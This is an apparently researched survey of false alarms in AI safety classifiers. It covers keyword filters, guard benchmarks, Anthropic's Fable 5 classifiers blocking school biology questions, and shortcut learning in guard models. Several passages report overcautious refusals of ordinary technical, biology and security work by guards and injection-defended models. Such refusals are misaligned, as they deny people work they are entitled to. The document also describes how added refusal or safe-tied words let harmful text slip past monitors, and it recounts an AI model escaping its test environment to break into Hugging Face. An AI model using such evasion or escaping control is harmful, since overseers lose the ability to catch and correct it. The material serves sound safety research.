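An operator could add an exception for "kill the process". The filter would then need similar exceptions for "kill the thread", "kill the server" and "kill it", where "it" may refer to something named only in an earlier sentence. The first exception would also let through "kill the process that runs the hospital's alarms", which is harmful even though "kill" has its technical sense. Exceptions for technical senses would not help with the sentence about the poison centre, because "poison" has its usual meaning there.

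The sentence about the bruise gets through only because "injection" is not on the list, and an operator who wanted to catch more harmful text would probably add it. If the filter required two different listed words, it would let through every sentence except the one about heart attacks, but it would also miss any harmful text that used only one.

Long answers and long conversations are more likely to match a filter than short ones. Matching words are also more common in some subjects than in others. For example, "kill" may appear in every paragraph of a guide to managing computer processes but never in a guide to spreadsheets. A filter with a modest average false alarm rate can therefore be useless for one subject and cause no trouble in another.

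### Tests built from trigger words

Karne used XSTest, a set of harmless and harmful requests, to check for false alarms. Some of the harmless requests contain a trigger word in a harmless sense, and others ask for private details about fictional people. The harmful requests prevent a guard from getting a good overall score by letting everything through.

NotInject is a set of harmless requests that each contain one, two or three words typical of prompt injection attacks, so every flag is a false alarm. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on these requests. The percentages imply 113 requests for each number of such words.

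| Guard | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Granite's increase, from 2 false alarms to 12, is clearly more than chance. Qwen3Guard went from none to 4 and WildGuard from 1 to 3, which could easily happen by chance with groups this small. LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms in 339 requests, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.9%.

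Most guards directly predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead hides some of a text's words and measures how well it can restore them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It then chooses the label that let it restore the words better. Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the guard account for the whole text instead of its most alarming fragments.

A guard can also avoid false alarms by flagging very little. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on NotInject either, but its three versions had average F1 scores of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.75 on six other benchmarks, compared with 0.85 for LLaDA-Guard.

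False alarms were much more common on PHTest, a set of requests that a program generated to look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Lek and colleagues used only those that annotators had marked as harmless. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of them, compared with 20% for the largest Qwen3Guard, 23% for WildGuard, and 27% and 72% for two versions of Granite Guardian. So LLaDA-Guard's perfect score on NotInject doesn't mean it can handle trigger words in general.

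These scores are all for requests, but an output filter can also wrongly flag a harmless answer because the question was harmful. Lek and colleagues attached the same 250 safe responses first to safe requests and then to unsafe ones, and asked the guards to judge only the response. The share flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging responses. A filter with this weakness could block a chatbot's safety advice because the user's question sounded dangerous.

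### Near-zero rates on mathematics and code

Other studies report almost no false alarms on technical text. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Sing Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a probe that scores every token as a model writes and flags a response if any score passes a threshold. With the larger of the two main models tested, the probe flagged an average of 0.08% of requests and 0.01% of responses across five ordinary question datasets, and none in mathematics or programming.

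*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents HERALD, a method that checks only requests. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and HERALD measures how strongly the activity in each layer points in a direction associated with harm. This measure tends to rise steadily from layer to layer for harmful requests, but stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. Across four language models, HERALD flagged none of the harmless requests in a programming set or in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

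Mohammad and Bayazıt say that HERALD wrongly flags, on average, fewer than 1.5% of harmless requests across seven datasets. On one of them, a collection of general instructions called Alpaca, it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1%, depending on the model.

The choice of test explains most of the gap between these results and those on trigger words. Both Ant Group and Lek and colleagues tested WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, so the table compares the share of harmless requests that each guard flagged in their tests.

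| Test set | Content | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0% | 0% |
| MBPP | Short Python tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly | General instructions | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| NotInject | Three trigger words | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| PHTest | Requests that look harmful | 23% | 5% |

WildGuard's false alarm rate ranges from zero to 23%, depending on the text it checks. A school problem about sharing apples contains nothing alarming, and a short Python task rarely involves killing processes or defending against attacks. Zero false alarms on such text shows that numbers and code do not confuse a guard, but it is little evidence of how the guard would treat a manual on computer security.

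An operator's overall false positive rate depends on its mix of traffic. Suppose 95% of harmless requests are ordinary and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of these, while the other 5% are full of trigger words and it wrongly flags 20% of those. The overall rate is then only about 1.1%, but more than 90% of the false alarms come from the requests full of trigger words.

A word list should show an even sharper contrast. A list made from NotInject's trigger words would flag all 339 of its requests, since each contains at least one of those words, but probably almost nothing in GSM8K. Majhi and colleagues' regular expressions varied similarly on more general requests, adding hundreds of false alarms on one set and none on another.

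### Claude Fable 5 and the school biology questions

Claude Fable 5 is a widely used product that has raised false alarms on technical subjects. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with learned classifiers that passed some requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

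That month, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reported a test on 120 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The questions were the first 15 in each of eight subjects, and each was sent separately through Claude Code with an instruction to give only the letter of the answer. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them under the same conditions.

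| Subject | Blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| School mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked biology question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how cells use the energy of electrons. A blocked chemistry question was about how many phases can exist together in a mixture of three components. The answers were single letters, so the questions probably caused the blocks.

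The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects were chosen. The safeguards blocked 72% of the questions in biology, virology, chemistry and medicine, and none in the other four subjects. Someone who used Fable 5 only for econometrics might never have noticed the classifier. This is how the safeguards can trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and still block every school biology question.

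With 15 questions per subject, the rates are imprecise. A subject with all 15 questions blocked could have a true block rate as low as about 78%, and one with none blocked could have a rate as high as about 22%. The difference between school biology (15 blocks) and virology (11), which the test's report emphasises, could be due to chance. The questions were also the first 15 in each subject, not a random sample. The report warns that the results describe one moment, because Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model.

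The computer security result covers knowledge questions, not practical work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in early testing Fable 5 had automatically passed routine tasks, including incident response and basic forensic work, to Opus 4.8. The safeguards may have reacted more readily to requests for practical work than to questions about concepts, although neither source tested this directly.

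When the test ran in Claude Code, the block produced an error message instead of a reply from another model. According to the test's report, one such error can stop a larger job that several agents share.

### A broad policy or a faulty detector

A filter can block harmless text either because the operator's policy covers it or because the detector misclassifies it as something the policy covers.

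Suppose a company blocks all biology requests, and its users send 10,000 harmless requests, 300 of them about biology. A perfect biology detector blocks those 300, so its false positive rate is 3% if the aim is to stop harm, but zero if the aim is to enforce the policy. If a worse detector also blocks 50 chemistry questions, better training could remove those 50 errors, but the company would have to narrow its policy to allow the 300 biology requests.

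The report on the June test calls the blocks in biology, chemistry and medicine a "mis-fire", but Anthropic said in August that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. By that account, the classifier worked as intended when it blocked the question about giraffes.

Some of the other results look more like detector errors. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported at launch that Fable 5 would hand over "certain" chemistry requests, which suggests a narrower rule than the one for biology. The question about phases in a mixture is standard coursework and probably fell outside the chemistry rule. Four virology questions got through a policy that was supposed to block nearly all biology, although some may have been about public health.

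Anthropic chose such a broad policy because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that harmful and beneficial requests in biology can look alike. For example, researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. According to Anthropic, sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

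The policy also allows for classifier errors. Anthropic describes a safety margin of content that it blocks even though it is very likely harmless. Without this margin, small classifier mistakes would let some dangerous content through. The margin can shrink as the classifier gets better at telling harmless content from dangerous content.

This makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. Anthropic's August post applies it to harmless requests inside the margin. Its later system card for Fable 5.1, a technical report on the model, defines false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block. That definition leaves out harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, so a developer using it can report fewer false positives while blocking just as many harmless requests.

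For the August update, Anthropic consulted internal and external experts on its rewritten rules and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the fallback model about 85% less often. Everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly get through, and more clinical work should too. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Anthropic says Fable 5 is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

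Since Anthropic changed the policy and the detector together, the 85% figure doesn't show how much each contributed. It also counts every diverted request, including those Anthropic still wants to divert, so it doesn't measure the change in the false positive rate. Making the classifier less sensitive would produce the same kind of drop. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. Its announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether diverting fewer requests reduced safety.

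### Cybersecurity blocks in later releases

Fable 5 became available again on 1 July 2026, after US export controls had interrupted access, with an additional cybersecurity classifier. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, in over 99% of cases the classifier blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the controls.

Some users thought the returning model had become worse. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) writes that an outside tester found the model itself unchanged. The classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

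Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September together with Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with fewer safeguards, so comparing them shows how the safeguards affect performance. According to paddo, Anthropic's own results show that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards had triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Going by that description, these were detector errors, and they affected ordinary programming work that contains many technical trigger words.

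According to the system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because Fable 5.1 was more capable in it. The safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic had thus improved the detector while deliberately keeping the policy broad.

The newest release, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's early figures from its chat app and two of its agent products. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all the blocks were in these two areas, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been in cybersecurity, since only that mix gives an overall drop of 55%.

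Fable 5.2 still blocks high-risk cybersecurity work, such as writing exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses). It also blocks most biology research tasks. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but as with the August update, counting blocks cannot confirm that.

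Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Checking the user's identity helps when a security tester and a criminal send the same request.

### The complaint from security teams

Security teams have reason to dislike broad safeguards, since most of the material they handle looks like an attack. In *The safety penalty* (25 August 2026), Bianco of Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that restrictions meant for the general public hold back defenders. An analyst may need a model to explain a working exploit or decipher disguised malicious code. If the model refuses, the analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly while an intruder is still inside the network.

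Bianco's main example is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with its safeguards removed when the model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By Bianco's account, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but lost time.

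Bianco argues that attackers don't face the same delay because they can choose a model that does not refuse. Openly available models have also closed much of the gap in reasoning ability, so defenders gain less than they used to by accepting the restrictions. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

The argument is plausible, but the post supports it with an example rather than measured refusal rates. The example also doesn't show whether a separate classifier blocked the request or the model declined because of its safety training. This matters because an operator can adjust or remove a separate filter without retraining the model.

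Anthropic wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, published before Bianco's post, that its Cyber Verification Program already reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted defenders, and that it was expanding the program. Customers on its enterprise plans could also use Mythos 5 to scan their own code for weaknesses. Axios reports that OpenAI similarly gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity.

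Vetted access addresses part of the complaint by letting a developer keep a broad policy for the public without applying it to every professional. But a small company that has never needed a forensic investigator is unlikely to have applied for it before its first break-in, and a code scanner will not help the company work out what an intruder has done.

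## Keyword dependence inside learned classifiers

During training, a classifier can learn to flag text based on trigger words instead of meaning, which is called a keyword shortcut. WildGuard was not given a list of banned words, yet it wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless but alarming requests in PHTest.

### How training creates the shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier to lower its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. Suppose the training data has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and the classifier can see only whether one particular word is present. The weight that minimises the loss is then the log-odds ratio,

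w = ln[(a / b) / (c / d)],

where a harmful and b harmless texts contain the word, and c harmful and d harmless texts do not.

| Word | Harmful texts with it | Harmless texts with it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bypass" | 200 | 10 | 3.2 |
| "today" | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| "recipe" | 10 | 100 | −2.4 |

A classifier that ignores the words gives every text a 50% chance of being harmful, and its average loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If it uses "bypass", it gives texts with that word a 95% chance, because 200 of the 210 in the training data are harmful, and its average loss on them falls to 0.19. The loss does not depend on why a text contains the word. Technical manuals often use "bypass" harmlessly, but if the training data has few of them, treating them differently barely lowers the average loss.

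A neural network could also learn to recognise intent, but training pushes it less towards doing so once a keyword already brings its predictions close to the labels. In the standard training method, each example changes the weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. When the keyword raises a harmful text's predicted probability of harm from 50% to 95%, that gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, so the text has only a tenth as much influence on what else the network learns.

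In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence in reasoning models they trained to refuse harmful requests. In the first 40 training steps, the models came to rely on the formatting around the training prompts. From step 40 to step 100, that reliance weakened, but the models refused more and more harmless requests. The researchers attribute this increase to sensitive words, an explanation they inferred from the training curves. After that, the models were earning nearly the maximum reward and had little left to learn from. The study concerns the models' own refusals rather than a monitor's verdicts.

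Features other than words can become shortcuts too. For an early version of *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers translated only the harmful training examples into other languages. The guard then gave the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" a harm score close to the maximum, because Chinese characters appeared in its training data only in harmful text.

### Keyword bias in request guards

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, searched guards' training data for words that could act as shortcuts. They ranked each word w by its local mutual information with a label y (safe or harmful):

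LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[p(y | w) / p(y)].

The logarithm measures how much the word raises the chance of the label, and multiplying by p(w, y) gives more weight to common words. With the counts above and natural logarithms, "bypass" scores 0.1 × ln(0.95 / 0.5), or about 0.064. A word that appears in two harmful texts and no harmless ones scores only 0.0007.

The words most strongly tied to the safe label in WildGuard's training data were typical of questions and had nothing to do with safety. This happened because the harmless prompts were mostly questions, while the harmful ones tended to be instructions.

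Tasawong and colleagues then tested whether such words affect verdicts on requests. They first built meaningless strings of up to 100 words tied to the harmful label. WildGuard and NemoGuard generally flagged more of these strings as they got longer, and flagged them more often than strings of random words. This is weak evidence of a fault, since it is debatable whether a guard should pass a string of alarming words.

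The second test is more convincing. The researchers added words tied to the safe label to 683 harmful requests and left the original text intact. NemoGuard then let through 135 of the requests and WildGuard let through 20. Judging by their recall on the same benchmark, they would have let through about 40 and 5, respectively, without the added words. The added words therefore lowered NemoGuard's recall by about 14 percentage points and WildGuard's by about 2.

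WildGuard also did worse on benchmarks whose vocabulary differed from that of its training data. The table shows the share of words in harmless requests that came from each keyword group. The last column is calculated from the study's reported precision and recall.

| Harmless requests from | Tied to "safe" | Tied to "harmful" | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33% | 17% | |
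| XSTest | 29% | 13% | 1% |
| JailbreakBench | 4% | 31% | 45% |

Vocabulary may not explain the whole difference, because JailbreakBench's harmless requests also cover much the same topics as its harmful ones. Results on XSTest's harmful requests suggest that WildGuard does more than count keywords. Words tied to "safe" make up 36% of these requests, a higher share than in the safe training prompts. A guard that only counted these keywords would have missed most of the requests, but WildGuard caught 91.5%.

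Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining. They shuffled the words of each request, which destroys the meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted part of the shuffled text's score from the original score. This removed some correct verdicts along with the mistakes, because the keywords had contributed to both. At full strength, correcting for words associated with the harmful label raised WildGuard's average precision from 69% to 75% but lowered its recall from 94% to 86%. Correcting for words associated with the safe label raised recall to 95% but lowered precision to 65%.

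### Refusal wording in answers

Those tests all used requests, but guards that check outputs rely on their own shortcut. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in two training sets.

| Training set | Type of response | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Refusals | 0 | 10,651 |
| WildGuardMix | Other answers | 8,341 | 2,294 |
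| GR-Train | Refusals | 114 | 19,636 |
| GR-Train | Other answers | 20,491 | 2,833 |

In GR-Train, the log-odds weight for a refusal is −7.1, more than twice the size of the weight for "bypass" in the invented example. In WildGuardMix it is minus infinity, because no refusal is labeled harmful. This imbalance arises because developers often collect harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without that training. Real refusals are usually harmless, so treating a refusal as a sign of harmlessness works well except when a response also contains harmful content.

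Feng and colleagues created such responses by adding a refusal sentence to each of the 282 harmful responses in a test set, WildGuardTest, and changing nothing else. They tried three refusal sentences, and three neutral sentences as a control. The table shows the share of all 282 responses for which at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard | Caught before the change | Lost to a refusal sentence | Lost to a neutral sentence |
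|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 76% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 77% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | 65% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

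WildGuard caught 67% of the harmful responses at first, but only about 30% after the researchers added a refusal sentence, whichever one they used. A single sentence changed its verdict 26% of the time on average. On a second test set, the loss reached 59%. For the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models, refusal sentences lowered performance on WildGuardTest only slightly more than neutral sentences did.

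Training data could explain these differences. WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix and GuardReasoner on GR-Train. The two Nemotron guards, which were barely affected, were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain a danger or offer other help instead of simply refusing. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the training data caused the differences.

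WildGuard did more than match words. The complete refusal sentence changed its verdict for 21% of the responses and a partial refusal for 5%, but a fragment that used some of the same words without refusing anything never changed it. WildGuard had apparently learned to recognise refusals, which takes some understanding of language, but gave them too much weight.

Some developers explicitly program a guard to treat refusals as safe. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model that makes separate predictions about safety, refusal and type of harm. One of its decision rules labels a response safe whenever the model predicts a refusal, even if the model also predicts that the response is unsafe. The main benchmark results use a different rule that leaves out the refusal prediction, so they do not show how much harm the first rule would let through.

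### Models trained to resist injected instructions

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) studied StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a language model to resist instructions hidden in the text it processes. A false positive here means that the model itself refuses a harmless request, since neither method is a separate monitor.

The researchers used 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". About half of the texts were about computer security.

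| Model | Refused, general texts | Refused, security texts |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ on Llama 3 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| SecAlign on Llama 3 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| SecAlign on Mistral | 2 of 30 (7%) | 20 of 31 (65%) |

StruQ refused about as often in both contexts. SecAlign accepted instructions to override a timeout but refused guidance on bypassing certificate checks in a test environment. Li and Zhao conclude that SecAlign had learned to react to a trigger word combined with a security topic. This shortcut is more selective, but it still blocks the people most likely to need such guidance. Li and Zhao trace it to training data in which attacks often contain trigger words and security topics, while harmless texts with the same words are rare.

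The defended models also missed many of the 289 attacks. StruQ on Llama 3 missed 63% and SecAlign missed 73%, compared with 17% for Llama 3 without either defence. The researchers chose the examples to expose failures and say the set is not meant to estimate typical performance. They included 160 of the attacks (55%) because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had not, which could account for most or all of the drop in detection. The refusal rates on harmless texts have a similar problem. Selection less obviously explains the difference between SecAlign's results on general and security texts, although each group has only about 30 examples.

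The scoring may also overstate the number of misses. An attack counts as caught only if the model refuses, so ignoring the injected instruction and continuing with the original task would count as a miss.

Keywords cannot explain all the unnecessary refusals either. On 97 ordinary tasks involving software tools, models trained with SecAlign refused at the first step 46% to 47% of the time, before reading any outside text. Undefended models did so at most 1% of the time. This training seems to have made the models less likely to use tools at all.

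### Pairs that share their vocabulary

The log-odds formula suggests that training on more harmless texts that contain a keyword would reduce the classifier's dependence on it. If 200 of the 1,000 harmless texts also contained "bypass", its weight would be zero and the classifier would have to use other features.

HaloGuard 1.0, which checks requests, applies this idea on a large scale. Language models wrote its training data, which covers 2,940 subcategories of harmful and harmless subjects. For each harmful subcategory, the models wrote harmless counterparts with the same topic and, where possible, the same alarming words, but a different purpose. For example, a request for help with a chemical attack might be paired with a question about the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Each harmless version takes one of nine approaches, such as law, history, journalism or medicine.

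The source data included 155,769 of these harmless counterparts. The final set has about 1.26 million examples, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary. The developers kept both members of a pair in the same part of the data, because a guard trained on one and tested on the other might score well only by memorizing the topic.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven request benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, which has 7 billion parameters. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger HaloGuard model had an F1 of about 92, but its report gives two different false positive rates, 3.5% and 4.7%.

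It is unclear how much of this is due to the pairs, because the comparison is between complete guards with different models and training data. HaloGuard also had an advantage on three of the seven tests, which come from WildGuard, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat, because its developers used the training portions of those collections as style examples for their own data. They used XSTest in the same way, so a good XSTest score would be poor evidence that HaloGuard no longer depends on trigger words.

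The false positive rate did not stay low in multilingual tests either. The smaller model wrongly flagged 22% of harmless requests in English, 63% in Southeast Asian languages and 69% in Indic languages. The pairs had been translated too, so balanced examples evidently do not guarantee a good boundary in every language. The developers attribute the errors to limited coverage of harmful and harmless text in the weakest languages.

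Karne's retraining experiment gives cleaner evidence that balance helps. It also shows that adding only harmless examples can teach a guard to treat a style of wording as harmless. HaloGuard's nine approaches could cause the same problem if the guard learned to treat a historical or legal framing as a sign of safety. To reduce that risk, its developers applied framings such as role play to both harmful and harmless examples.

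Liu and colleagues look for the words that trigger refusals instead of trying to cover every subject. They hide one word of a harmful request at a time and measure how much the model's probability of refusing changes. They then have a language model write harmless requests containing the most influential words and add these to the training data. The complete method reduced unnecessary refusals by more than 58%, but it also corrects for formatting shortcuts, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the added requests alone.

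Another approach is to disable the parts of a trained network that carry the shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) studied text classifiers and found that some attention heads (components that pass information between words) push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole text. Switching off selected heads can weaken the shortcut.

Feng and colleagues did something similar to seven of their guards, switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they examined. On WildGuardTest, the average share of harmful responses that the guards missed because of added refusal sentences fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Average F1 on unaltered responses barely changed, and the guards could still recognise genuine refusals. The choice of components matters, however, because switching off only neurons in WildGuard stopped the refusal sentences from affecting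 its verdicts but cut F1 from 76 to 42.

Disabling components takes much less work than building a million examples. Feng and colleagues needed at most 450 examples and a few hours on one graphics processor for each guard. But someone has to find the shortcut first, whereas pairs can weaken many shortcuts at once, including words nobody has identified as a problem. Pairs are therefore the better choice for a developer who is training a new guard anyway.

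### How to tell whether a shortcut has gone

A high benchmark score cannot show that a classifier has stopped using a shortcut, because the benchmark may contain the same shortcut. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) tested linear probes that had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the original prompts. When the researchers removed the telltale vocabulary, the AUROC fell below 0.10, far worse than chance. The probes then ranked most harmful prompts below harmless ones, so the remaining cues must have been misleading.

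Removing words can also remove evidence that a good detector should use, so the paper adds a fairer test that pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their vocabulary. Standard probes struggled on this test too. Training probes on such pairs helped substantially, but this was shown only in a pilot study.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) presents a three-step audit and applies it to guards that approve or block AI agents' actions. Each step supports a stronger conclusion than the one before.

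1. Check whether a crude cue predicts the labels. In one dataset, the name of the tool an agent was about to use predicted the label with an F1 of 0.90. This fell to 0.50 when the test came from a subject area absent from the training data. The result shows that the dataset has a shortcut, but not that any guard uses it.
2. Check whether the guard's decisions follow the cue. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74% of the safe actions whose history contained a certain tag around outside text, and 0.4% of those without it. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the tag may not have been the cause.
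3. Change only the cue and see whether the decision changes. Rewording the tag in 64 cases lowered Haiku's block rate by 8 percentage points. Replacing the tools' names with meaningless codes raised it by 11.

The third step needs controls because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Demirkiran and Ernstberger sent every version three times, in mixed order, and included a dummy edit that changed only the spacing. The dummy edit lowered the block rate by less than 2 points. Haiku blocked every unsafe action in every version, so the edits affected only false alarms.

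The same edits changed GPT-5.6 Luna's block rate by 0 and 1 points, even though it had also blocked tagged safe actions more often at the second step. A guard may therefore not depend on a feature that is associated with its blocks. Haiku's sensitivity is not necessarily a fault, because the new tag marked the text as untrusted more clearly, and a tool with a meaningless name could reasonably make a guard more cautious. The researchers did not have people check that the edits preserved the meaning.

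Paired edits test only the cue that was edited. Even for that cue, if none of 64 verdicts changes, the true rate of change could still be about 5%. Feng and colleagues tested their repaired guards on a third dataset and with refusals in new positions, and the improvement largely held. But they reused their three refusal sentences, so a differently worded refusal might still cause the guards to make errors.

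A convincing test of whether a classifier still relies on keywords would use new wordings and new sources, and would measure both missed harmful outputs and wrongly blocked harmless ones at a fixed threshold. Otherwise, a classifier could appear to have stopped relying on keywords when it was only flagging less, or more, of everything.

### Where a rule comes from and what it depends on

A detector can learn a rule that depends on keywords. Lexical classifiers always do, including the one in Luo and Gowda's study that had learned to recognise the phrasing of tutorials. SecAlign appears to respond to a combination of trigger word and topic, which resembles a rule that an operator could have written by hand. WildGuard's reaction to refusals depends instead on what a sentence means, but it can lead to the same kind of mistake.

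Pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share vocabulary can help measure how much a classifier depends on keywords. If both requests in each pair contain the same listed words, a word list gives them the same verdict, so its recall equals its false positive rate and the gap between the two is zero. A detector that judged intent perfectly would have a gap of 100 points. WildGuard's gap is about 90 points on XSTest and 54 on JailbreakBench. These figures are only rough indications because neither benchmark matches its requests word for word, but they place WildGuard well above a word list and, on JailbreakBench, well below a perfect detector.
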